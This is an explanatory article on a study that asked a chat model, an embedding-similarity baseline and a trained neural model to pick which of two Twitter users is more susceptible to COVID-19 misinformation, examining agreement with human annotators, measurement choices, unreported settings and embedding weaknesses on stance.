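# Asking a chat model which of two users is more susceptible to misinformation: agreement with human annotators and with embedding baselines

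## What it means to judge which of two people is more susceptible

Susceptibility to misinformation is how readily a person believes false or misleading claims, changes attitudes or behaviour because of them, and passes them on. People differ widely in it. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) cites a US survey in which 73% of participants reported encountering misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, yet by May 2023 less than 20% of the US population was unvaccinated. Psychologists usually measure susceptibility by asking people questions. A newer line of work estimates it from people's social media posts. In one version, a chat model, which is a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, is given posts by two users and has to name the more susceptible one.

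Misinformation here covers any false, inaccurate or misleading claim, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. In *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a review of research on health claims, Alabri (2026) describes three forms of susceptibility: judging a false claim to be accurate, letting it shape one's attitudes, intentions or behaviour (for instance, by putting off a vaccination), and passing it on. Alabri joins the three with "and/or", so someone who does only one of them still counts as susceptible.

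Alabri's definition doesn't say how to weigh belief against sharing, which matters when comparing two people. For example, one user might believe that 5G phone networks make people more vulnerable to the coronavirus but never share the claim, while another finds it ridiculous and reposts it as a joke. The first user is more susceptible if susceptibility means belief, and the second is if it means sharing. Such a case is plausible, since *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) asked survey participants about belief and willingness to share separately and found the two related but distinct.

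Susceptibility also varies within one person. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, says that it depends on the claim and its audience. For example, people generally find misinformation more believable when it comes from their own group. But Alabri reports work by Scherer and colleagues in which people who fell for false claims on one health topic tended to fall for them on others as well. Susceptibility is therefore stable enough to call a trait, but judging one user more susceptible than another means comparing their averages over many claims, and a different selection of claims might reverse the result.

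### A trait that nobody can observe

Psychologists call a trait latent when nobody can observe it directly and researchers have to infer it from something they can observe, such as answers, test scores or actions. In *Decoding Susceptibility*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023) treat susceptibility as latent because, they argue, only users know what they believe about a given post. Their use of the word varies somewhat. The abstract equates susceptibility with degree of belief, the introduction adds being misled, and the instructions to their human raters add sharing.

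Researchers usually measure susceptibility by self-report, in which people state their beliefs in a questionnaire. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* (Roozenbeek, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) surveyed about 5,000 people in Britain, Ireland, the United States, Spain and Mexico in spring 2020. Participants rated the reliability of nine statements about the virus from 1 ("very unreliable") to 7 ("very reliable"). Six of the statements contained misinformation, such as the claim that gargling salt water or lemon juice reduces the risk of infection, and each participant's average rating of those six was their susceptibility score. The mean score over all participants was 2.46. National means ranged from 2.31 in the first of two British samples to 2.78 in Mexico, so on average, participants in every country leaned towards disbelief.

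People can score high on such an index for different reasons. Hubeny and colleagues distinguish people who are bad at telling true claims from false ones, people who accept nearly everything they read, and people who accept whatever suits their existing opinions. An average over false statements alone doesn't separate these groups, so many psychologists now use both true and false items and look at discernment, the ability to tell them apart.

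The full version of *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023) has 20 news headlines, ten real and ten fake, and the participant marks each as true or false. A participant who marks everything true and one who marks everything false both score 10 out of 20, although the first has accepted ten fake headlines and the second none. Maertens and colleagues therefore report a person's general distrust and naivety alongside the total. These tendencies can also differ considerably between experiments. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 US experiments with 11,561 participants, who classified about 68% of headlines correctly. Overall, the participants leaned towards neither "true" nor "false", but in individual experiments they leaned clearly one way or the other.

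Even a good questionnaire would not settle every comparison between two people. Maertens and colleagues argue that the field has no agreed way of defining or measuring susceptibility, and that researchers often assume, without checking, that the scales they create themselves measure the same thing. For example, someone who marks every statement false would get the best possible score on a scale made up only of false statements, but would do no better than chance on a test of telling true statements from false ones.

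### From questionnaires to posts

Questionnaires also have practical limits, which led Liu and colleagues to look for an alternative. People may misreport their beliefs, and two participants may interpret the same point on a belief scale differently. Collecting answers also takes labour and money, which keeps samples small. Roozenbeek and colleagues paid each respondent between £1.00 and £1.90 for a survey of 20 to 25 minutes. The three surveys that Choi and colleagues used had 1,571 participants in total and cost about $15,000 in participant payments alone. These sums are affordable for a research project, but the cost grows with every participant, and a survey yields no score for anyone who did not take it.

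Posts, by contrast, already exist, so Liu and colleagues were able to apply their post-based method to 100,000 Twitter users, about twenty times the number in the five-country survey. They reasoned that people reveal some of their personality, emotions and habits of thought in what they write, and that believing a false claim makes a person more likely to share it. Both assumptions are plausible, but it still takes a large inference to get from what someone chose to publish to what that person believes.

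There was no established measure of how susceptible these Twitter users really were, so Liu and colleagues paid human annotators to read users' posts and judge them, and checked the method against those judgements. The earlier problem with rating scales then arose again, this time for the annotators.

### Ordering two people without a scale

In pointwise scoring, a rater scores each item separately. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks which of two items has more of the quality being judged. Suppose a strict annotator and a lenient one score users' susceptibility from 1 to 7. The strict one would give Ann a 3 and Ben a 2, and the lenient one would give Ann a 6 and Ben a 5, so both consider Ann more susceptible. But if the strict annotator scores only Ann and the lenient one scores only Ben, Ann gets a 3 and Ben gets a 5, which reverses the order both annotators would give.

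Raters differ in strictness. Many also favour one region of a scale, such as the middle, as *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) points out. Annotators who only choose which of two users is more susceptible have no scale to use differently. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* describes this advantage for judgements of other people.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone described comparative judgement in the 1920s, and it is now used well beyond psychology. According to *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025), it is especially useful for qualities that are hard to specify. In one study the paper cites, 142 Brazilian legislators compared pairs of ministries and chose the one they thought their party would prefer to hold in a coalition. The study did not need a formula for a ministry's worth. Susceptibility,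 with its three loosely connected parts, is similarly hard to specify.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing pairs and by giving ratings. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), averaged 0.795 with pairs and 0.697 with ratings. This is good evidence that comparing improves agreement, but the gain may not be the same size for susceptibility, because the experts could see the whole painting, whereas an annotator must guess at a person from a handful of posts.

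One drawback of comparing two people is that it shows which is more susceptible but not how susceptible either is, so Ann may be judged more susceptible than Ben although both are hard to fool. Another is that the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people, so 50 people make 1,225 pairs. Comparison also doesn't resolve disagreement about what "susceptible" means. If one annotator thinks mainly of belief and another mainly of sharing, they can choose different users even if both read the posts correctly.

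### A chat model in the annotator's place

A chat-model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a verdict that a human rater would otherwise give. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and used it because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Their judges either graded a single answer from a chat assistant (pointwise judgement) or chose the better of two (pairwise judgement), the same two kinds of judgement that human raters make.

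A judge works zero-shot when its prompt contains only instructions, with no worked examples, and the model has had no training on the task. In few-shot prompting, as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes it, the prompt first presents some example pairs with the correct choices, to steer the model towards the desired style of decision. Zero-shot prompting is cheaper and simpler, but the model has to infer what a susceptible person's posts look like without examples.

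Judging which of two users is more susceptible means inferring a trait of each person from their posts, whereas a judge comparing two assistant answers can inspect everything it is judging. A model may therefore be good at picking the better of two answers but still poor at picking the more susceptible of two people.

A program can also rank users without a chat model, by using embeddings to measure how closely their posts resemble known misinformation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content have similar embeddings. The program does this without any instructions about what susceptibility is.

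Each method is scored by agreement, the share of user pairs on which it picks the same user as the annotators' combined votes. Since each pair has only two users, random guessing would produce 50% agreement on average. A method with 60% agreement is therefore only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement would show only that a method matches the annotators, who cannot observe susceptibility either.

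Liu and colleagues tested three methods against human annotators' choices of which of two Twitter users was more susceptible to COVID-19 misinformation. They published the study in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. A small neural network that they trained on records of who reposted false tweets agreed with the annotators on 72.90% of user pairs. A plain embedding similarity with no training on the task agreed on 63.55%, and a chat model prompted zero-shot agreed on 62.62%. The chat model was gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which OpenAI released in November 2023. This result is for one older model with one prompt, so it doesn't measure how well current models do.

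## The task given to the annotators and to the chat model

Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 110 pairs of Twitter users and collected three human judgements on each pair. The annotators were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each received $0.50, which Liu and colleagues say worked out to more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. If the $0.50 was for a single pair, an annotator spent less than about four minutes on it.

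In the earlier paper *How Gullible Are You?* (2019), Shen, Cowell and colleagues built a prediction model on crowd workers' annotations of five types of susceptible Twitter user. Liu and colleagues instead asked for comparisons between users.

### The annotators' screen

An earlier version of the paper, *From Scroll to Misbelief* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), reproduces the screen that the annotators used. The screen showed five tweets by "User A" and five by "User B", each set in chronological order. The instructions defined the more susceptible user as the one more likely to "believe, be influenced by, and propagate" COVID-related misinformation, and gave retweeting as an example of propagation. They did not explain how to weigh the three parts.

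The four possible answers were "Definitely User A", "Probably User A", "Probably User B" and "Definitely User B". Annotators were to choose "definitely" if they were highly confident and "probably" if they were not entirely sure. They could not answer "neither" or "can't tell". Even if both users seemed resistant to misinformation, the annotator had to pick the more susceptible one, because Liu and colleagues wanted to rank users rather than classify them. Annotators also had to select the tweet that best showed the chosen user's susceptibility, or the one on which they had based their decision.

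Suppose that Ann is User A and Ben is User B, and that the screen shows these invented tweets:

| | Ann (User A) | Ben (User B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week three of home schooling. Send coffee. | Retweet of a doctor explaining how to fit a mask |
| 2 | Retweet of a news report on rising case numbers | No flour in the shops again |
| 3 | Retweet of a post claiming that gargling salt water kills the virus | Retweet of a newspaper article on vaccine trials |
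| 4 | Who is making money out of all these tests? | My sister is back on the ward tonight. So proud of her. |
| 5 | Retweet of a video of a skateboarding dog | The council's reopening plan makes no sense |

Ann's third tweet makes the choice easy. Most annotators would probably answer "Definitely User A" and select that tweet as their evidence. If the screen had shown a football score instead, neither user would have shared anything false. One annotator might then read Ann's question about the tests as a sign of a taste for conspiracy theories, and another might read it as a fair question about public money. A third might take Ben's complaint about the council as a sign of distrust in the authorities. They would all still have to choose, so an answer of "Probably User A" might be little more than a guess. Ann and Ben are the same people in both versions, so the difficulty of a pair depends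 partly on which five tweets the annotators see.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how forced choices affect tests of chat-model judges. Suppose two annotators both think either answer is reasonable, but one tends to pick the first user and the other tends to pick the second. They will often vote differently despite holding the same opinion. A chat model may also tend to pick one or the other, and a simple agreement score would count any mismatch with the annotators as an error. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for cases where both are. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that ranked best under the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for more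 than one reasonable answer.

The "probably" answers let annotators express doubt, which recovers some of the information that a forced choice loses. However, they don't distinguish an annotator who leans towards Ann from one who sees no difference between Ann and Ben.

### The chat model's version

Liu and colleagues gave the chat model almost the same text as they gave the annotators, with an identical definition of susceptibility. Like the annotators, the model had to choose a user even when both seemed resistant. But it had to answer with only "A" or "B", so it could not state its degree of confidence, identify a telling tweet, or write out any reasoning before answering.

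The two tasks were closer in *Tiny Moves* (2026), which gave two human experts the exact prompt it gave a chat model for flagging errors. In the susceptibility study, the annotators' task arguably encouraged more care than the model's, since having to point to a tweet gave them a reason to reread all the tweets.

The single-letter format makes scoring easy, but it does not show which pairs the model was unsure about. With the four-answer format, Liu and colleagues could have checked whether the model disagreed with the annotators mainly on pairs where it answered "probably". This matters because a judge that is wrong mostly when it signals doubt is easier to use safely than one that is wrong at random.

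### Turning three votes into one answer

Liu and colleagues combined the annotators' votes on each pair into a single answer, the gold label. They counted each "definitely" as 1 and each "probably" as 0.5, and chose the user with the higher total. They dropped pairs with equal totals.

When all three annotators choose the same user, there is no tie. The table shows the result when two choose Ann and one chooses Ben.

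| The two votes for Ann | Ann's total | Ben's total from one "probably" | Ben's total from one "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "definitely" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One of each | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both "probably" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (tie) |

A tie is possible only when one "definitely" vote opposes two "probably" votes. The table also shows that Ben can never win with only one vote, even a "definitely". Every pair kept in the study therefore has the same gold label that an unweighted majority vote would have given it. The only effect of the confidence ratings was to remove three tied pairs, leaving 107.

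Annotators had disagreed on all three dropped pairs, so removing them probably made the set slightly easier. With so few pairs, the effect on the results must be small.

### How far the annotators agreed with each other

Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74 among the annotators. Kappa is agreement between raters corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

Here P is the observed share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, and E is the share expected by chance, given how often raters use each answer. Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance, and 1 if they always agree.

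Kappa has several versions, such as Cohen's, which compares two raters, and Fleiss's, which handles more than two. Liu and colleagues do not state which they used, whether they counted two answers (A or B) or all four, or whether they calculated it before or after dropping the ties. Converting 0.74 into a percentage therefore requires assumptions.

The simplest approach is to merge "definitely" and "probably" and assume that annotators chose A and B equally often, which is plausible if users were labelled A and B at random. E is then 0.5, and P is 0.5 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.87, so two annotators would pick the same user in about 87% of pairs. If 60% of the answers were A, the figure would rise only to 87.5%. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters made yes-or-no judgements about whether a chat model's responses violated a rule, with a kappa of 0.76. The same calculation gives 88% agreement for those raters,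 close to the actual 88.9%.

If Liu and colleagues treated the four answers as separate categories, E could be as low as 0.25. A kappa of 0.74 would mean that two annotators gave the same answer at least 80.5% of the time. They would have chosen the same user at least that often, and probably more often, because "Definitely User A" and "Probably User A" both choose User A.

Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, would have suited these data well. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) use it in *AltRA-Test* because it works with several annotators, missing annotations and ordered answers. On an ordered scale, it counts "definitely A" against "probably A" as a smaller disagreement than "definitely A" against "definitely B".

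### What a human would score

The 87% estimate also suggests that the annotators split two to one on about 21 of the 107 user pairs, or about one in five. Three annotators form three pairings. All three pairings agree when the vote is unanimous, but only one does when the vote is split. If s is the share of user pairs with a split vote, average agreement between two annotators is therefore 1 − ⅔s. Setting this equal to 0.87 gives s = 0.195.

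All three annotators match the majority on a unanimous pair, and two of the three match it on a split pair. An annotator therefore agrees with the majority on average 1 − s/3 of the time, or 93.5%, where s is the share of pairs that are split. This overstates how well annotators would do under the same conditions as the chat model, because each annotator's own vote helped form the majority. A fairer comparison is with a fourth annotator who, like the model, had no vote.

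How often a fourth annotator would match the majority depends on where the disagreement comes from. Suppose 74% of pairs are obvious to everyone and annotators choose at random on the other 26%, such as Ann and Ben without the salt-water tweet. The fourth annotator would match the majority on all of the obvious pairs and half of the others, or 87% overall. If instead all pairs are equally hard, each annotator would have a 7% chance of going against the usual choice, and the fourth would match the majority about 92% of the time. A reasonable estimate of the human ceiling is 87% to 92%, provided that the assumptions behind the 87% are right.

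Omar and colleagues argue that we can't tell whether a judge's score is good or poor without knowing this ceiling, since even a human would not score 100%. Here the ceiling is far above the chat model's 62.62%. The model disagreed with the gold label on 40 pairs. Even if these included all of the roughly 21 split pairs, the model would still have contradicted three unanimous annotators on about 19, so difficult pairs can't fully explain its low score.

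A direct test would be better than an estimate, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes one. Each annotator is left out in turn, and both that person's answers and the model's are compared with those of the remaining annotators, so the person gains no advantage from having helped form the majority. The model wins against the person left out if it does about as well, with some allowance for its lower cost, and it passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 examples.

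According to Omar and colleagues, the earlier test also needs the same people to annotate every item, but crowdsourcing workers often don't, since they may stop after a few. Liu and colleagues collected three annotations per pair but do not state how many people supplied them. The newer test by Omar and colleagues doesn't need this information. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human answers each, replaces one of the three with the model's answer, and measures how agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough, so the 107 pairs would probably be sufficient. Both tests appeared after the susceptibility study, but anyone who has the individual votes and the model's answers could still run them.

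### Unreported settings

Liu and colleagues give the exact version of the chat model and the full prompt, but they leave out several other details that could have affected the result.

They do not state whether they ran each pair in both orders. A chat model's choice may depend on where each user's tweets appear in the prompt. If each pair was run in only one order, an answer of "A" could be due to User A's tweets or to their position. Swapping the users and asking again would show how many answers depended on position. The annotators may also have favoured one side of the screen.

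They also do not report the sampling settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. At higher temperatures, the same prompt may produce "A" on one run and "B" on the next, especially if the two users are close in susceptibility.

This is why it matters that the number of runs is also missing. With 107 pairs, one changed answer moves the agreement score by almost a percentage point, so a second run could have produced a noticeably different score. Guerdan and colleagues deal with this by sampling a judge's answer to each item repeatedly to estimate how often it gives each answer.

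The most consequential omission may be which users the pairs were drawn from. Liu and colleagues had two large sets, and the pairs could have come from either. One was the 6,908 users they collected to train and test their own model. Slightly more than half of these had retweeted known COVID-19 misinformation, and the rest followed the author of such a tweet but had not retweeted it. About half of random pairs from this set would match a known sharer with someone from the other group, which would probably make the choice easier than it is between ordinary users. The trained model might also have seen some of these users during training, giving it an advantage over the chat model. The other set was the 100,000 users they scored later, and pairs from it would probably be harder to judge.

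It is also unclear how they selected the five tweets per user. They write that their own model represents users by their original posts, but the two example histories in the appendix consist entirely of retweets. If the annotators and the chat model also saw mainly retweets, they had little of the users' own writing to judge by.

Rerunning the chat model can no longer fill these gaps. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for 28 September 2026, and by November it no longer listed the model among upcoming retirements. After a shutdown, researchers' programs cannot query a model through the standard API, so such a result can be checked only against saved answers. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compares 54 chat-model judges, comes with its dataset of 1,994 items, each rated by three experts, and the scripts that calculate its statistics. Liu and colleagues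 promised to release their code and all the data they collected, which could at least show where the pairs and the tweets came from.

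## The two embedding methods: plain similarity and a trained model

The cosine baseline is the plain embedding similarity that Liu and colleagues tested, and the trained susceptibility model is their small neural network. Both depend on a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns text into an embedding, so a weakness in the encoder can affect both.

### From posts to one vector per user

Liu and colleagues used the encoder all-roberta-large-v1. It splits a post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, taking the surrounding words into account. It then averages these vectors into one for the whole post. ATYUN's *all-roberta-large-v1*, a copy of the encoder's documentation, gives the length of that vector as 1,024 numbers. The vectors are useful for showing which texts are close together, but the individual numbers generally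 have no meaning that anyone could name, such as "about vaccines".

The encoder learned this from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, the documentation for the software library that offers the encoder, says the library's general-purpose encoders learned from more than a billion pairs. According to PromptLayer's *all-roberta-large-v1*, the training was contrastive, meaning it moved the vectors of a true pair closer together and those of mismatched texts further apart.

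Liu and colleagues represented each user by averaging the embeddings of the user's recent posts. For each misinformation tweet, they used posts from the ten days before it appeared, a window they considered long enough to supply plenty of text and short enough to reflect the user's current state. A user's vector can therefore differ from one misinformation tweet to the next.

Averaging works for any number of posts, but it gives rare ones little weight. If a user posts one false cure and 49 remarks about other things, the false cure makes up a fiftieth of the average. A human reader might base the whole judgement on that one post, and the annotators were asked to pick out the most telling tweet.

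### Ranking users by cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In an example from Sentence Transformers, which uses a newer encoder, the question "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" has a similarity of 0.61 to a sentence about Mars's reddish colour, 0.44 to one about Jupiter and 0.19 to one about photosynthesis.

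The cosine baseline scores a user's susceptibility as the similarity between the user's vector and a misinformation tweet's vector. In a pair, the user with the higher score counts as more susceptible. Liu and colleagues don't say how they combined the scores for different tweets, but with their trained model they averaged over all the misinformation tweets, and they presumably did the same here.

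If so, the baseline in effect compares each user with an average misinformation tweet. When every tweet's vector has the same length, averaging a user's cosines with many tweets ranks users in the same order as taking one cosine with the average of those tweets. Claims about 5G, salt water and vaccines partly average out, leaving mainly what the tweets have in common, including the subject of the pandemic and perhaps a distrustful tone.

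An invented example with three numbers per vector shows how this can go wrong. The first number measures how much a text is about vaccines, the second its stance on the false claim (positive for support, negative for opposition), and the third how much it is about football. One user debunks vaccine myths all day, while the other believes them but mostly posts about football.

| | Vaccines | Stance | Football | Cosine with the misinformation post |
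|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation post | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| Debunker | 0.95 | −0.31 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Believer | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

All three vectors have a length of about 1, so the dot product nearly equals the cosine. For the debunker, the shared topic contributes 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and the opposite stance subtracts only 0.31 × 0.31 = 0.10. For the believer, topic contributes 0.38 and stance 0.05. The baseline therefore scores the debunker as far more susceptible.

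The believer is not an extreme case. Someone who repeated the false claim in one post out of three and wrote about football in the other two would have roughly this vector after scaling to length 1. If the believer posted only about vaccines, the cosine would be 1 and the baseline would get the order right, even though stance has little weight. The method fails when users differ more in how much they post about the topic than in what they think about it.

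### Whether embeddings separate stance from topic

Real encoders make the same kind of mistake. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), Truong, Verspoor and colleagues tested all-mpnet-base-v2, a close relative of Liu and colleagues' encoder. It gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real", so a cosine baseline would place the denial closer than the emphatic agreement.

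*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) reports a larger test, using 11 datasets from online deliberations in which people wrote their own opinions and rated statements by others or by an AI. The test checked whether statements a person rated higher were closer to that person's own text than statements they rated lower. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the higher-rated statement was closer in 57.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

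A language model then rewrote participants' opinions in two ways. One version kept most of the wording and reversed the stance, and the other kept the stance and changed the wording. Most of the four encoders usually placed the version with similar wording closer to the original. Out of 875 cases, all-mpnet-base-v2 placed the version with the same stance closer in only 8.2%, and the best encoder did so in 48.3%, about chance.

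However, the two don't usually conflict so sharply. Blair and colleagues found that people approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. They suggest that people who share an opinion often share vocabulary. The same may hold for misinformation, since believers may use phrases that other people rarely use except in mockery. The cosine baseline can therefore do better than guessing, as its 63.55% agreement with the annotators suggests, without representing stance well. How much the problem lowered that agreement depends on how many active debunkers were among the 107 pairs, which nobody has reported.

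The problem was already known when Liu and colleagues presented their study. At the same conference, *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) described how sentence encoders group texts by topic but struggle to tell opposing views apart. Sun, Huang and colleagues attribute this to the training data in *Position* (2025). For example, a search engine's training pairs reward an encoder for matching a question with a text on the same subject, whatever side the text takes. In their tests of implied meaning, including stance, leading encoders did only slightly better than a method that represents a text by the words it contains.

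Larger encoders don't solve this by themselves. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), Sparacino, Toni and Dejl instructed Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an encoder with about eight billion parameters, to find arguments for or against a given claim. On one dataset, 39.7% of the arguments it retrieved were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Further training on examples of this mistake cut the figure to 2%. But on another dataset, this training raised the share of retrieved arguments that took the requested side but were about a different claim from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training examples reduced this side effect without removing it.

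There is also evidence that embeddings contain more information about stance than plain cosine similarity captures. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes classifiers that compare a text's embedding with two reference vectors, one for support and one for opposition, both fitted to human-written texts. The classifiers used large encoders with an instruction naming the topic, and two of the encoders reached accuracies of about 85% to 90%. The cosine baseline had neither an instruction nor a reference vector for opposition.

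Training an encoder for stance doesn't guarantee good results, either. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), an encoder designed to capture stance scored 100 messages about climate change. Its scores correlated moderately with ratings by the paper's authors, and were noisier for messages that doubted human-caused climate change. That is worrying for research on misinformation, where the sceptical messages are often the most important.

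A chat model should have an advantage here. *ArguAgent* (2026), which describes a system for grouping school students by their opinions, reports that an embedding method put "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" close together, while a language model separated the two positions more reliably. But reading a student's direct answer is much easier than inferring susceptibility from tweets, so we can't infer from this how large the advantage should be for pairs of Twitter users.

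### How the trained model works

The trained susceptibility model can learn to give more weight to whatever information about stance the embeddings contain. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, meaning that training did not change it, and added a small neural network on top. The network takes the user's vector E(u) and the misinformation tweet's vector E(p), 2,048 numbers in all, and produces a single susceptibility score:

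s(u, p) = suscep(E(u), E(p))

Each score applies to a specific pair of user and tweet, because the same person may believe a false claim about vaccines but not one about 5G.

Since nobody can observe susceptibility, there were no correct values of s to train on. Liu and colleagues instead used s to predict something observable, namely whether the user reposted the tweet:

probability of reposting = σ(E(u) · E(p) · s(u, p))

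Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for x = 0, more for positive numbers and less for negative ones.

The debunker and the believer show how this can correct the baseline. Their dot products with the misinformation post are 0.81 and 0.43. Suppose the network learns to score the debunker −2 and the believer 2. The debunker's repost probability is then σ(−1.62), or about 17%, and the believer's is σ(0.86), or about 70%. The model predicts that the believer is more likely to share the misinformation, even though the debunker's posts are more similar to it.

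Blair and colleagues give good evidence that this correction is possible without changing the encoder. When they had people's votes on a topic, they trained a simple projection of frozen embeddings to pick out the directions that best predict those votes. The projection outperformed their retrained encoder. In one example, an opinion had a similarity of 0.87 to its reversed version and 0.82 to a reworded version with the same stance. The projection changed these similarities to −0.74 and 0.99.

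Liu and colleagues included the dot product in their formula because people have other reasons for sharing or not sharing, such as mood or fear for their reputation. But the dot product mainly measures how similar the user's posts are to the tweet, so it may reflect interest in the topic but reflects little of the user's mood or concern for reputation.

Multiplying by the dot product can also distort the scores of users with little interest in the topic. When the dot product is positive, only a negative s can bring the probability below 50%. A football fan with no interest in the pandemic might have a dot product of 0.1 and a 10% chance of reposting a given false tweet. To produce that 10%, the formula needs a score of about −22. For the debunker, whose dot product is 0.81, a score of about −2.7 gives the same probability. The fan therefore looks eight times as resistant as the debunker,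 although we know nothing about what the fan believes. The trained network may not reach such extreme values, but the formula pushes it in that direction. Adding a separate term for interest, instead of multiplying, would have let the model attribute the fan's low chance of reposting to a lack of interest.

### How Liu and colleagues trained it

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Liu and colleagues combined two losses. The first is cross-entropy, which is −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model gave the believer a 70% chance of reposting the tweet and the believer reposts it, the loss is about 0.36. If it gave the debunker a 17% chance and the debunker reposts it, the loss is about 1.8.

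The second is a triplet loss, which compares three users' scores for a tweet. The "anchor" is any user, the "similar" user did the same thing as the anchor (both reposted or neither did), and the "dissimilar" user did the opposite:

triplet loss = max(0, (s_anchor − s_similar)² − (s_anchor − s_dissimilar)² + 1)

Suppose the anchor scores 2 and the similar user 1.5. If the dissimilar user scores −1, the formula gives max(0, 0.25 − 9 + 1) = 0, so the loss has no effect. If the dissimilar user scores 1, the loss is 0.25, and training pushes that user's score away from the anchor's. The triplet loss only groups users, so reversing the sign of every score would leave it unchanged. Cross-entropy makes reposters score high rather than low. It had a weight of 0.9 in the total loss, and the triplet loss had a weight of 0.1.

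The misinformation came from two existing collections of tweets, one about COVID-19 vaccines and one about COVID-19 more broadly. The collections held 14,218 misinformation items in total, but Liu and colleagues kept only the 1,271 tweets retweeted by users they could include. From these they built 7,658 user-tweet pairs. In 3,811 pairs the user had retweeted the tweet, and in the other 3,847 the user had, as far as they could tell, seen it but not retweeted it.

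The second group is less certain, because Twitter gave researchers no data on who had seen a tweet. Liu and colleagues assumed that the author's followers had seen a tweet if they were active between ten days before and two days after it appeared. Some of these followers must have missed the tweet, and others may have believed it without passing it on, but the model learns to treat both as resistant.

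The first group has the opposite problem, since people sometimes repost a false claim to mock it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but believe that ironic reposts are rare. They also argue that collecting people's reasons for reposting would be practically impossible at this scale. That is a fair practical defence, but the model still learns from sharing, so any difference between sharing and believing carries over into its scores.

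To get one score per user for the comparison with the annotators, Liu and colleagues averaged s over all the misinformation tweets in their dataset. They also rescaled the scores to run from −100 to 100. The rescaling doesn't change which of two users scores higher, but because of it, a score of 0 doesn't necessarily mark a neutral user.

### What predicting reposts shows

Liu and colleagues set aside 10% of the pairs, about 766, for a final test. The model correctly predicted whether the user had reposted the tweet in 78.11% of them. Always answering "no" would be right only about half the time, so the model clearly learned something useful, but it is harder to tell how much of that was about people.

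A model might be able to take a shortcut on Liu and colleagues' data. There were 787 tweets in the reposted group and 1,028 in the other, but only 1,271 different tweets overall, so 544 must have been in both. The other 727 (57%) had only reposters or only non-reposters, so a model could get the answer right for those tweets by recognising the tweet and ignoring the user. This would work on the test pairs if the same tweets also occurred in training, and Liu and colleagues don't state whether they kept the training and test tweets separate.

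Such a shortcut would help little in choosing between two users. Both users' scores are averages over the same tweets, so anything the model has learned about a tweet alone should raise or lower both scores about equally. The 78.11% may therefore overstate how well the model distinguishes between users. Agreement with the annotators tests this more directly, though it involves far fewer pairs.

Another possible shortcut is how often people retweet in general. Someone who retweets dozens of posts a day is more likely to have retweeted a false one, and so to be in the first group. If the user histories contained retweets, as the published examples do, the encoder could detect the "RT" label at the start of each. The model might then score heavy retweeters as susceptible even if they rarely believed false claims. This would be only partly a mistake under the annotators' instructions, which counted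 spreading misinformation as part of susceptibility.

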